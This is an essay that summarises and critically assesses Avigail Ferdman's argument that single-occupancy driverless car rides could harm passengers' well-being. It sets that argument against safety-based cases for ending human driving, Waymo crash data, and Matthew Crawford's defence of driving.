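# Avigail Ferdman's "Bowling alone in the autonomous vehicle": driverless cars and human well-being

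## The article and the debate it entered

An autonomous vehicle, or driverless car, drives itself. Philosophers and engineers have debated the ethics of such cars for more than a decade, mostly focusing on crashes. Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Haifa, focuses instead on passengers' well-being. In *Bowling alone in the autonomous vehicle*, Ferdman (2022) argues that a transport system dominated by single-occupancy rides (trips with only one passenger) could be bad for human well-being, even if the cars are safe, because passengers would have few occasions to use their capacities to know, to be sociable and to will. She has in mind fully automated cars that need no driver on any road, whereas current robotaxis work only within limited areas of some cities.

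The journal AI & Society published the article online in September 2022 and in print in June 2024 (volume 39, pages 1171–1183), so a catalogue may list it as Ferdman (2024). Ferdman's *Correction* (2023) concerns only two entries in the reference list, both for her own earlier papers.

The title echoes Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000), which Ferdman does not cite. Putnam, a political scientist at Harvard, claimed that Americans had for decades been losing social capital, his term for the networks between people and the trust and mutual help that grow out of them. In a December 2000 C-SPAN interview, also titled *Bowling Alone*, he explained that his title referred to the fact that more Americans were bowling than ever, while league bowling had fallen by about 60 percent. He also said that every extra ten minutes of commuting means 10 percent fewer dinner parties, club meetings and family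 dinners.

Even Putnam considered commuting a minor cause. Caletrío's (2014) review of *Bowling Alone* cites his rough guess that urban sprawl accounted for about 10 percent of the decline and television for 25 percent. In Response's *Are We Still Bowling Alone?* (2004), the sociologists David Caddell and David Diekema pointed out that people also withdrew from community life in small towns, where commuting is not an issue. The lone bowler suits Ferdman's thesis as an image, but Putnam's ten-minute rule is not evidence for it, because he was counting what time in the car does to the rest of the day, whereas she looks only at what happens to the passenger during the ride.

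### Trolleys, blame and privacy

When Ferdman wrote about driverless cars, much of the discussion concerned the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, which Philippa Foot made famous in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill one. A human driver in an accident has no time to reason about such a choice, but programmers must decide in advance how a car will behave, so the trolley problem began to look like a design problem.

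Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) reviewed 238 academic publications for *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* and found that more than half referred to the trolley problem. They had started with 720 records and removed duplicates and ineligible items, which left 195 theoretical and 43 empirical publications. They reconstruct the literature's reasoning roughly as follows: driverless cars ought to save lives, but they will still meet some dangerous situations, and a few of those will force a hard moral choice; such choices resemble the trolley problem, so somebody should work out the best answer and program it into the cars.

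Scholars disagreed about the resemblance. Critics objected that such cases would hardly ever occur, that the person at the switch knows exactly who will die while a car has only probabilities, and that the scenario requires a vehicle that is under control yet cannot avoid hitting someone. Defenders turned to less extreme cases. In one, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge. A programmer has to make that choice, which puts one person at slightly more risk than another even though nobody is choosing a victim.

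Researchers didn't agree on the right answer either. Some philosophers proposed programming cars with an established moral theory, such as utilitarianism. Others surveyed the public, most famously in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's preferences about whom a car should spare. In these surveys, people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in a car that protects its passengers however much that harms others.

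The companies building the cars wrote about almost none of this. Martinho and colleagues read 86 business and technical documents from 29 companies with permits to test in California, and found none of the trolley cases that academics discuss. The companies wrote instead about "edge cases", which are rare and dangerous situations, and about using radar, simulation and lower speeds to handle them. Intel promised that its system would always brake in time for a pedestrian, unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast". Nuro came closest to the philosophers' puzzle, but its version was easy because its delivery vehicles carry no passengers and can put the safety of people outside ahead of the groceries.

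More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other topic on the list of 21 that Martinho and colleagues used. None addressed fairness or hidden costs. The second most common topic combined well-being with the common good and sustainability. But Martinho and colleagues chose safety, accountability and human oversight for closer reading, so their review gives little idea of what the companies meant by well-being. Companies write such documents for investors, customers and regulators, which makes them a poor guide to what engineers discuss among themselves.

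So many people help design and run a driverless car that it may be unclear who should be held responsible for a crash, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Companies also disagreed about whether a remote human operator may overrule the car. Mercedes-Benz and Intel seemed to leave the final decision to the vehicle, while AutoX seemed to leave it to the operator. Ferdman's survey of the field adds concerns about explainability (whether people can understand why the car did what it did), privacy, and individual autonomy. Some philosophers have also asked whether people would have a duty to stop driving if driverless cars became safe enough.

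Ferdman observes that nearly all of this concerns the behaviour of the machine or of the people who decide how it will behave. She asks instead what a person "can be and do inside the machine" on an ordinary trip. She was not the first to look beyond the trolley problem, and she cites earlier work on justice in transport and on who would control the roads if large companies owned the cars. She adds a theory of well-being to that work.

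The change of question matters in practice because hardly any passenger will ever face a trolley case, while a commuter may take two ordinary rides a day for decades. Even a slight effect on each ride could add up to a significant one, though it could also stay slight, and Ferdman has to show that it adds up. She grants that driverless cars may reduce accidents, spare people the stress of driving and help those who cannot drive. Better engineering would not resolve her worry, which would apply even to a car that never crashed.

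### Perfectionism

Ferdman uses perfectionism to evaluate riding in a driverless car. Perfectionism is the theory that people's lives go well when they develop and exercise their human capacities in worthwhile pursuits. Despite its name, it does not require people to be flawless. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and Ferdman takes her version mainly from the contemporary philosophers Thomas Hurka, Richard Kraut and Gwen Bradford.

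Perfectionism is easiest to understand by comparing it with its rivals. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and desire-satisfaction theorists think it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. If a man spends every evening for forty years on an undemanding phone game, enjoys it, and wants nothing else from his evenings, hedonists and desire theorists have little to object to. A perfectionist thinks he has missed something, even if he never feels the lack.

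Philosophers often describe what he has missed using an objective list, which names things that are good for a person whatever that person feels or wants. The usual entries are knowledge, friendship, achievement and moral goodness. The list alone does not show why these things belong on it and others do not. The capacities help explain this, because people gain knowledge by exercising their reason, form friendships by exercising their sociability, and achieve things by exerting their will against difficulty. Ferdman borrows an example from the philosopher Christine Sypnowich: children who study Shakespeare pick up vocabulary and reading skills that they will use later, but knowing the plays is also good for them in itself.

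In a footnote, Ferdman declines to decide whether exercising a capacity is valuable in itself or only as a way of getting the goods on the list. The answer matters a good deal to her argument. A passenger who finds plenty of knowledge and friendship elsewhere in the day loses little from an idle ride if exercise is only a means, but still loses something if exercise is valuable in itself.

Perfectionism resembles the better-known capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who also care about what people are able to do and be. Sen and Nussbaum want people to have the opportunity to use their capacities, and treat whether they take it as a separate question. Perfectionists care whether people use those capacities and what they achieve by doing so. For example, a passenger with forty free minutes and a good book in her bag might spend the whole ride watching short videos. She has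 the opportunity to read, but a perfectionist thinks that is not enough because she does not use it.

Ferdman says that this emphasis on exercise will guide her discussion of the car. Yet she mostly concludes that the single-occupancy ride would offer too few opportunities for people to exercise their capacities. To infer a loss of well-being from this, she needs the causal claim that people exercise their capacities less when their surroundings give them less occasion to. She accepts this claim, because she thinks capacities need something to trigger them and wither without exercise. This is also why she chose perfectionism, which lets her judge a street or the inside of a car by what it prompts people to do.

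Ferdman turns to technology with a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we should refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not merely experience doing them, and because we want to be a certain kind of person, such as brave or kind, which someone floating in a tank is not. Ferdman concludes that a technology can give people all the pleasure they want and still be bad for them if it stops them from using their capacities as creatures with bodies. Her standard is therefore that technology should help create surroundings in which people use their senses and develop their capacities in a well-rounded way.

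Nozick's thought experiment supports only part of Ferdman's argument. It is a strong case against the view that only pleasure matters, but a weaker one against desire-satisfaction theorists, who can reply that the person in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one. A driverless car also differs greatly from the tank. The passenger knows where she is, gets out after half an hour, and can read a real book or ring a real friend on the way. Someone could accept Nozick's argument and still think the ride harmless, so Ferdman's case depends on what she says about the ride itself.

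Ferdman wants to show that perfectionism is a useful tool for examining new technology, and she says she is not defending it against other theories of well-being. Her argument therefore depends on accepting perfectionism, and a hedonist who expects the rides to be pleasant has no reason to be troubled by it. But it may also persuade some people who reject perfectionism. Most people want friends and want to understand the world around them, so a desire-satisfaction theorist would also count it as a loss if the rides got in the way of that.

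### From walking to the driverless car

Ferdman had been working towards this argument for some years. In *Walking and Its Contribution to Objective Well-Being* (2019) she addressed planners and urban designers, who in her view had studied how walking makes people feel and neglected what it lets them do. A walker moves slowly enough to take in a street with all the senses, and has attention to spare for new ideas. Pedestrians settle among themselves how to pass one another, while drivers depend much more on rules and penalties. Walking even counts as an achievement, she argued, if a modest one, because it takes some willpower to leave the car at home. (The reference list of the 2022 article omits this paper. The "Ferdman 2019" in it is a work of political philosophy, *A perfectionist basic structure*.)

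In 2019, Ferdman objected to driving partly because it keeps the mind on the road and leaves no room for thought. A driverless car removes that problem. She acknowledged this, but replied only briefly that the passenger would still be sitting down and that moderate movement is better for creativity. That reply is weak if the passenger now has an hour free to think. A fuller one had to explain what would fill the hour, and Ferdman found part of the explanation in a 2020 paper on corporate ownership of automated vehicles.

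*Well-being and mobility* (Ferdman 2021) extended the comparison to cycling. It groups walking with cycling, as active ways of getting about that use many capacities together, and driving with riding in a driverless car, because the traveller sits still in both. A driver who becomes a passenger therefore stays in the same group. In 2022 Ferdman kept the contrast but focused on the passenger who rides alone, in a car whose operator may profit from keeping the passenger looking at a screen.

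## Ferdman's argument that riding alone is bad for us

Ferdman's argument joins a claim about human capacities to a guess about how people will use driverless cars. It has six steps:

1. People develop a capacity only if something in their surroundings prompts them to use it, and without exercise the capacity withers.
2. Open-minded spaces, which have many uses and bring different people together, provide plenty of these prompts. Single-minded spaces, which have one use, provide few.
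3. Single-occupancy rides may come to dominate transport, because many people prefer to ride alone and because companies can sell one passenger's attention more easily than a busload's.
4. The inside of such a car would be a single-minded space.
5. Passengers would therefore have fewer occasions to exercise their capacities during the ride, which may reduce their well-being.
6. This gives people a moral reason to resist that future and look for alternatives.

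The first step explains why half an hour in a car might matter. What people have practised shapes what they choose to do next, so the effects of dull surroundings can outlast the ride. A commuter who gets out of the habit of dealing with strangers may start to avoid them at other times too. But by the same reasoning, what people do during the rest of the day also matters. Someone who teaches all morning and plays football in the evening gets plenty of practice at using her capacities, and Ferdman does not estimate how much dull travel it would take to weaken them.

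The terms in the second step, "open-minded" and "single-minded" space, come from a 1986 essay by the political philosopher Michael Walzer. People use an open-minded space, such as a busy city square, for many purposes, including some that its designers never foresaw, and they tolerate or even take an interest in what others are doing there. Planners or entrepreneurs design a single-minded space for one purpose, and people hurry through it. Ferdman adds that such spaces are bland and monotonous. The inside of a driverless car fits this description only in part, because the passenger meets nobody but can do many more things than a driver can. The fourth step therefore needs separate support, which Ferdman tries to give by going through the three capacities.

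In the third step, she assumes a plausible future rather than predicting one, and asks what would follow. She leaves out pooled rides and driverless buses for lack of space. She takes some early studies to suggest that people would rather ride alone. She also thinks the attention economy (the business of capturing people's attention and selling it to advertisers) would favour solo rides. A company that knows who is in the car can choose what to show on the screens, and even the route, to suit that person, whereas bus passengers with different tastes share the same screen.

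In her 2020 paper on corporate ownership, Ferdman speculated that companies that earn money from passengers' attention would also have a reason to make trips longer, which could worsen congestion. They might sell subscriptions that switch off the personalised content, which only some people could afford.

Ferdman's 2022 argument covers only passengers during the ride. She leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, as well as the benefits of reaching a destination. Those benefits matter most for elderly and disabled people, some of whom could use a driverless car to see friends when they would otherwise stay at home. She does not claim to show whether driverless cars would be good or bad for them overall.

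### Knowing

Ferdman takes her account of knowledge from Thomas Hurka, who thinks people understand most when they can use general principles to explain many particular facts. He calls this arrangement an explanatory hierarchy. For example, a woman who walks down the same street every day would begin to build one if she noticed that three shops had closed, then that all three were far from the bus stop, and then that small shops seem to depend on people waiting for buses.

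Ferdman argues that walking and cycling help with this partly because the body is moving. Movement gives people kinaesthetic awareness, the sense of where their limbs are and what they are doing, and she cites evidence that it also helps them form long-term memories. She concludes that walking and cycling "literally create space for knowing in the brain". Her source is a study of children learning geometry through movement in a classroom. This is thin support for a claim about commuters, because the children's movements were part of the lesson, while a commuter's movements are usually unrelated to what she is thinking about.

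The street also offers more to someone on foot. Ferdman uses the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for an opportunity to act that an animal can perceive and use in its surroundings, such as a low wall to sit on. Drivers and passengers perceive the street only by sight and sound, and Ferdman quotes the sociologists Mimi Sheller and John Urry, who complained that the car reduces a city to a two-dimensional view through the windscreen. She argues that a passenger who sits still and takes in fewer facts has less to build a hierarchy from.

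This is a good reason to think that a passenger learns less about the street than a pedestrian does, but the passenger may still learn more overall. By Hurka's standard, few sources of knowledge are better than a good history of the city, because its author has already connected the facts to the principles, and a passenger, unlike a cyclist, can read one on the way to work. Ferdman recognizes this difficulty and replies that passengers are unlikely to read or think much, because companies will be competing for their attention.

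### Sociability

Ferdman divides sociability into moral understanding and friendship. Moral understanding is the ability to handle the moral situations of daily life, and she thinks people have to be physically among others to learn it. They learn from gestures, from the way someone stands or walks, and from being moved by another person's distress. Pedestrians practice this all the time as they make eye contact, trust one another to behave sensibly, and see people who live differently from themselves. A passenger alone in a driverless car does none of this and does not even have to follow the rules of the road.

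Ferdman admits that ordinary cars already cut people off from one another. She fears that driverless cars would make this worse by replacing public transport, and that large companies would gain control of road space that is now open to anyone with a car. Her worry about isolation applies mostly to people who now travel by bus or train, since people who already drive alone have no fellow passengers to lose.

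Friendship, in the demanding sense that goes back to Aristotle, involves doing things partly for the sake of doing them together. It takes patience to keep listening when the conversation gets dull, and empathy to share a friend's joys and troubles without exhausting oneself. Ferdman is sceptical that a passenger could spend the ride on such friendships online, although some philosophers think genuine friendships can form there. On social media, people can leave any exchange as soon as it stops being fun, so they get little practice in patience. They also move quickly from one thing to the next, which makes empathy harder. Ferdman takes both points from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

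Her reply is more convincing about scrolling than about phone calls. Talking for half an hour with a friend whose marriage is breaking up takes a lot of patience, and a passenger can give the call her full attention, which a driver or cyclist cannot do. The comparison with walking is also less useful here, because many people walk to work alone, among strangers. Their walk may be good practice in moral understanding, but there is little reason to think it does more for friendship than a ride would.

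### Willing

The capacity to will is the power to make an effort and overcome difficulty for the sake of something valuable. Ferdman follows Gwen Bradford, who thinks this effort is part of what makes achievements valuable. The other capacities depend on the will, since studying and being patient with a friend both take effort.

Ferdman expects riding alone to weaken the will. People overestimate their ability to resist temptation. A passenger may get in intending to read a novel, but the company running the car earns more if she watches the screen, so it has reason to make the screen hard to ignore. Ferdman thinks this matters beyond the lost reading time, because whoever holds a person's attention also influences what she notices and which possibilities she takes seriously.

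Ferdman's reply to the objection that a passenger could read a book depends entirely on companies using screens in the car to sell the passenger's attention. Without the screens, or the company's interest in them, her argument gives no reason why the passenger couldn't read, think or ring a friend. The passenger would still be alone, but so is anyone who reads at home. The reply would lose most of its force if people owned their cars, paid for rides without advertising, or voted for a law against advertising in cars. Many people prefer to ride alone, but that would not support her reply.

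Bus passengers can use the same apps on their phones as people in driverless cars, so Ferdman would have to show that the cars' own screens make matters much worse.

If people exercise their will by overcoming obstacles, a car full of temptations should also give them a chance to exercise it, and finishing a novel there would be more of an achievement than finishing it in a library. Ferdman thinks surroundings should prompt the will and contain as little as possible that suppresses it. That is a fair answer if most passengers give in, because people who nearly always give in to temptation get little practice at resisting it, but it is a weak answer if many passengers manage to read.

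Ferdman has since also made the will central to a wider argument about digital technology. The philosopher Ryan Wittingslow objected that she had no good reason to separate digital technology from other kinds. In her reply, *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances* (2024), Ferdman agreed that there was no difference in principle. She argued that digital products still deserve special moral attention because they spread quickly and because many are easy or addictive by design, which weakens the will that the other capacities need.

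### A half-hour commute

How much a passenger loses depends on how she would otherwise have travelled. Imagine a woman who lives six kilometres from her office in a congested city and needs thirty minutes to get there by any means. She can walk for ten minutes and take a bus for twenty, or cycle, or drive alone, or ride alone in a driverless car. By Ferdman's standards, the four journeys compare roughly as follows:

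| Journey | Knowing | Sociability | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and bus | All the senses on the walk; a view and time to read on the bus | Strangers on the pavement and on the bus | Some effort to walk; her phone tempts her on the bus |
| Cycling | A moving body and all the senses, but she must watch the traffic | Eye contact and gestures with other people on the road | Steady effort, and more of it in the rain |
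| Driving alone | Sight and sound; she must watch the road but can listen to a podcast | A little give and take with other drivers | Little physical effort; she has to keep her eyes off screens |
| Riding alone in a driverless car | Sight and sound, with time to read | Nobody, unless she rings someone | Little effort; the car's screens and her phone both tempt her |

If she gives up cycling for the driverless car, she loses the movement, the effort and the contact with the street, and gains free time that she may or may not use well. Walking and taking the bus is a more mixed case than Ferdman's contrast between walking and riding suggests, because she spends two thirds of that journey sitting down, perhaps looking at her phone. But the walk and the other passengers still give her much that she would not get in the car.

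If she used to drive alone, she loses little, and perhaps nothing, by riding alone instead. She sits still and sees the city through a window either way. She no longer waves other drivers through at junctions, but that involved very little social contact. If she followed directions from her phone, she wasn't learning her way around either, since, as Ferdman points out, people who use navigation apps no longer have to gather and organise information from their surroundings. She may even learn more, because she can now read on the way. The effect on her will is the most uncertain. Driving forced her to ignore screens, and if she now gives in to them every morning, she will spend half an hour watching short videos instead of listening to podcasts.

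The effect on a whole city would therefore depend on which trips driverless cars replaced. Ferdman's case is strong if most passengers used to walk to a bus stop, but little of it applies, except her objection to the screens, if most used to drive alone.

The example also favours Ferdman's argument by giving every journey the same length. In many places a car would get the woman to work in fifteen minutes, and she could spend the other fifteen with her children. The argument leaves out such gains because it considers only the ride itself.

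### What Ferdman recommends

Ferdman briefly recommends that those who govern driverless cars examine how a system of mostly single-occupancy rides would affect well-being, then shape policy to keep the cars' benefits without creating single-minded spaces. In her view, if single-occupancy cars create such spaces, people have a moral reason to resist them and to develop alternatives, "technological or otherwise", that create open-minded ones. She does not propose banning or taxing solo rides, and she offers no rules for designing the cars. She also does not describe an open-minded driverless vehicle, although the pooled rides and buses she left out are obvious candidates.

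In 2020 Ferdman was more specific about whom to regulate, calling for regulation to anticipate and correct the side effects of corporate ownership, including longer trips, unproductive travel time and the unfairness of paid opt-outs. Corporate ownership is probably the better target, since her reply about reading depends on the companies' incentives. A rule against personalised advertising in cars would protect a passenger's reading time whether or not she rode alone. Ferdman has since applied the same concern to AI tools in general in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), and in the abstract of a talk she calls for regulation against "capacity-hostile" AI environments.

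Other reasons can outweigh a moral reason to resist something. Jeppe von Platz's *Negative Perfectionism* (2012) defends the similar principle that if a way of designing society's basic institutions promotes objectively bad living, that should count as a reason against it. Ferdman likewise treats well-being as one of several public ends that a political community should balance.

### The state and the good life

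Even a modest policy needs a justification, and many people reject perfectionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that the word can refer either to an account of well-being or to an approach to politics. Someone may think that people live better when they use their capacities and still think the government should not get involved.

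This objection can draw on Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt's *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021), although that paper is about crashes and risk, not passengers' well-being. They start from John Rawls's observation that reasonable people in a free society will continue to hold incompatible religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. Rules that affect basic rights must be acceptable to all of these people, so a state may not base them on one such doctrine alone. It must start with commitments that all reasonable citizens share, perhaps including a right to mobility. It then works out where these conflict, revises them where necessary, and adopts the most plausible system that results.

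Brändle and Schmidt give two main reasons for making this effort. Citizens who accept a rule because it fits their own convictions have no reason to overturn it when the balance of power changes. They also remain politically free, because they live under rules they would have chosen themselves on reflection.

Suppose a city limited solo rides because passengers were not exercising their capacities enough. A hedonist could object that she enjoys her ride. A religious man might spend his half-hour ride praying and think it the best part of his day. Both are being reasonable, and the city would be restricting their movement because of a theory they do not hold.

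Ferdman cites Brändle and Schmidt but does not answer them. She draws instead on the philosopher Rodríguez-Alcázar and his colleagues, who think that a political community should govern driverless cars according to its own general ends. Brändle and Schmidt suspect that this approach cannot properly distinguish legitimate from illegitimate authority, though they leave the argument for another time. The same suspicion would apply to Ferdman's proposal if a majority simply adopted her ideal as one of its ends.

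Ferdman's earlier article *A perfectionist basic structure* (2019) offers a better reply. She treats perfectionism as an account of what people owe one another, and argues that society's basic institutions should make room for diverse experiences and create open-minded environments. Otherwise, she says, rich or lucky people gain an unfair advantage in developing their capacities. A state could follow this advice without telling anyone how to spend a ride. It could keep the buses running and the pavements pleasant, so that people who cannot afford a lively neighbourhood or a car without advertising still have somewhere to meet others. Perfectionists who count autonomy as an objective good also have a reason to protect individual liberty, as Hurka explains in *Perfectionism* (2021).

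This reply helps Ferdman a good deal, because most people care about fairness whatever they think of perfectionism. But she set out to ask whether people actually use their capacities, and here she has to fall back on whether they have the opportunity to. A citizen who cares nothing for open-minded spaces may also ask why the state should fund them rather than cheaper parking.

In practice, Ferdman could often avoid the dispute. A city can charge for solo rides because they cause congestion, and restrict addictive screens to protect consumers, without taking a view of human flourishing. She would need perfectionism to justify restricting solo rides purely for the passenger's own good when they caused no congestion and carried no advertising, but she never proposes this.

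## The safety case for driverless cars and the case for driving

Almost everyone, whether or not they accept perfectionism, agrees that it is wrong to endanger others needlessly. Some philosophers argue from this principle that people should stop driving on public roads once driverless cars are safe enough, which is a more drastic conclusion than Ferdman's.

### Why driving could become like drunk driving

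In a paper attached to Monash University's *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018), a submission to Australia's transport regulators, the Monash philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers. They argued that once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, driving should be illegal, because human drivers will then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to risk a stranger's life is much weaker. Public support for drink-driving laws suggests that people resent such risks when they are unnecessary.

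Sparrow and Howard had little faith in cars that drive themselves under human supervision. A supervisor soon stops paying attention and then needs at least two seconds, perhaps more than thirty, to work out what is happening on the road. She also gets worse at driving as the car does more of it. They concluded that the safest car to sell would be one that needs no supervision.

Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, developed the comparison with drunk driving into a full argument. The argument applies only if driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes about as well, and impose less risk of death and injury on others.

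The argument then rests on one principle. If two available means serve a person's purpose about equally well, she must not use the one that puts others at significantly higher risk, even if the safer one is modestly more burdensome for her. Bhargava and Berkey think this best explains why drunk driving is wrong. A man who has been drinking must leave his car at the pub, despite the inconvenience, because driving home would endanger others. By the same principle, he should not drive sober if a safer driverless car could take him. That would usually be less of a sacrifice, since the driverless car would leave whenever he liked. The principle can apply even if sober drivers are less dangerous than drunk ones, because Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10 percent increase in risk as significant if it fell on a large population.

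Bhargava and Berkey would also ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars for use on public roads. People could keep driving their old cars during a transition period, because many could not afford to switch at once. They compare the ban to compulsory vaccination, which also protects people better when more of their neighbours take part. Driverless cars can coordinate with one another, so the benefits should grow faster than the number of cars. Bhargava and Berkey cite an estimate that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year at 10 percent adoption and 21,700 at 90 percent. They think the ban would be easier to justify than compulsory vaccination, because it does not intrude on anyone's body or expose people to a new kind of risk.

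Bhargava and Berkey accept that people who love driving would lose a pleasure, but consider the loss modest. They point out that nobody excuses drunk driving because drinking is enjoyable. Enthusiasts could still drive on racetracks and private roads.

But they use "cost" to mean anything that sets back a person's interests, including non-financial harms. If being driven were seriously bad for people, the principle would no longer require them to give up driving. So the argument depends on how much drivers lose by becoming passengers.

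### What the crash figures show

The best independent evidence on safety concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles of human driving. All the driving was in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and excluded freeways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than the human drivers' 4.06. Their rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 percent lower.

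Robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. To make the comparison with human drivers fair, the researchers read reports of 736 incidents involving Waymo and other companies and discarded the 78 percent they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have reported. These judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases as crashes, which worked against the robotaxis.

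In Phoenix, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers, but in San Francisco it was only 35 percent lower. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

Waymo publishes more recent and more favorable figures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

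The choice of baseline affects these numbers a good deal. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate about 1.3. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues don't adjust for unreported crashes, and they use the whole urban area, including Oakland. The robotaxis' injury crash rate in San Francisco is still much lower than that of human drivers, by about three quarters on one baseline and nine tenths on the other.

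Even 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths separately. Other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage needed for a similar comparison, so we can't assume their cars are as safe as Waymo's. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This probably explains only part of the difference, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off.

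The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A careful, sober driver could fairly say that she is safer than average, so the figures do not show how much risk she would spare others by taking a robotaxi. They are therefore better evidence for a ban on human driving, which would apply to all drivers, than for the claim that she is wrong to drive.

Waymo's cars already seem to meet the safety condition in the areas where they operate. They do not yet meet the other conditions, because most people cannot hire one where they live, let alone buy one.

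Safer cars could still cause more injuries overall if they added enough traffic. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half their miles in California carry no passenger, but they are probably still well short of that ratio. However, a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride adds a car to the road without removing a human driver. The safety case, like Ferdman's argument, therefore depends on which trips the cars replace.

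### Where safety and well-being conflict

Ferdman grants that driverless cars have benefits and says these "might be traded off" against lost opportunities to use human capacities, but she gives no method for weighing the two.

Many travellers may lose little by switching to driverless cars. Suppose the woman with the six-kilometre commute drives to work and back 230 days a year for forty years. If she is an average driver, Waymo's figures imply that switching to a robotaxi would spare her roughly a one-in-seventy chance of being in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. She would also spend about 9,000 hours as a passenger, but by Ferdman's standards a former driver loses little by becoming one.

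By Ferdman's standards, pedestrians and cyclists lose most by switching to driverless cars, and drivers lose least. The safety case for switching is also weakest for pedestrians and cyclists and strongest for drivers. Someone who cycles to work poses little danger to other people, so the argument about drunk driving gives her no reason to stop. She might be safer in a car, but Bhargava and Berkey do not think people are obliged to reduce risks they impose only on themselves.

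Access is a more serious problem for Ferdman. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to give freedom of movement to people who can't drive because of physical or cognitive limitations. A blind man who could get to choir practice without asking for a lift would have more opportunity to make friends and to sing well. These are gains by Ferdman's own theory, and they could easily outweigh a dull ride, but she leaves them out of her argument.

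Relief from the stress of driving matters less to a perfectionist, who does not measure a good life by comfort. Still, someone who arrives home less exhausted may have more patience with her children, and Ferdman wants people to develop patience.

Pooled driverless vehicles could satisfy both sides. A driverless minibus would have no human driver to make mistakes, and its passengers would ride together. Bhargava and Berkey want people to stop driving, but that does not require anyone to ride alone. Sparrow and Howard also care about more than crashes, since they say that policy should aim for the most socially and environmentally beneficial uses of the technology.

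Bhargava and Berkey disagree somewhat with Ferdman about the value of company. They list crowds and lack of privacy among the drawbacks that may excuse people from using public transport today, whereas Ferdman values being among strangers.

The two sides could also conflict over timing. If most drivers would give up driving only for a private driverless car, a city that discouraged solo rides would keep them driving for longer, and more people would die in crashes. Ferdman would then have to say how much delay she would accept for better shared transport, which is hard without a way to compare lives with lost opportunities.

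### Crawford's defence of driving

Matthew Crawford, a philosopher and mechanic, objects to driverless cars because he thinks driving is good for people. In *Why We Drive* (2020), he presents the cars as part of a wider change in which "the demands of competence give way to a promise of safety and convenience" (quoted in a Front Porch Republic review).

Crawford thinks that people learn about the world by acting on it, and that they flourish in "open problem spaces", which demand bodily and mental effort. A driver has to judge gaps, feel how the car grips a wet road and correct her mistakes. Crawford cites experiments in which cats and rats that moved under their own power did better than animals that were carried. A writer in Public Discourse who largely agrees with him doubts that this tells us much about people, who do not seem to suffer from taking a taxi. The experiments are also an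 imperfect match for driving, since a driver controls where she goes but sits for the whole journey.

Crawford also sees driving as a form of cooperation. When two cars meet on a narrow street, the drivers have to guess each other's intentions and work out who should reverse. He thinks people solve such problems through informal norms and a shared ability to predict one another. He connects this with democracy, which he thinks depends on people's willingness to presume that others are competent. The Public Discourse essay adds that drivers have to deal with people of other classes and races whom they might never choose to meet. It supports the connection with a 2018 study suggesting that social capital makes traffic safer. But the study may show only that people who already trust one another drive better, whereas Crawford's argument depends on driving making people more cooperative.

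In his review *the case for taking more risks*, Gray (2020) applies Crawford's argument to motorways that rely on automated control. He says they may have fewer crashes, but that driving loses its significance when the driver's decisions no longer matter. Daramus (2021) also admires Crawford's case for skill and judgement, but thinks the book underplays driving's environmental damage.

Crawford gives drivers a better reply to Bhargava and Berkey than that driving is fun. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that joy is the feeling of one's powers expanding (Mars Hill Audio, 2021). On this view, the pleasure of driving well comes from exercising an ability, unlike the pleasure of drinking, and its loss might be more than modest. A racetrack would not fully replace ordinary driving either, because it offers skill and speed but little of the everyday cooperation with strangers that Crawford values.

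But Bhargava and Berkey's principle applies to whatever purpose a person has. If her purpose is to move skilfully among strangers, a bicycle serves it at least as well as a car and is much less dangerous to them. For someone with a bad hip or a forty-mile commute, driving may be the only practical choice. Even then, the pedestrians she passes have not agreed to bear extra risk so that she can exercise her skills. Crawford's view that some risk is part of being fully alive is much more persuasive when people are risking only themselves.

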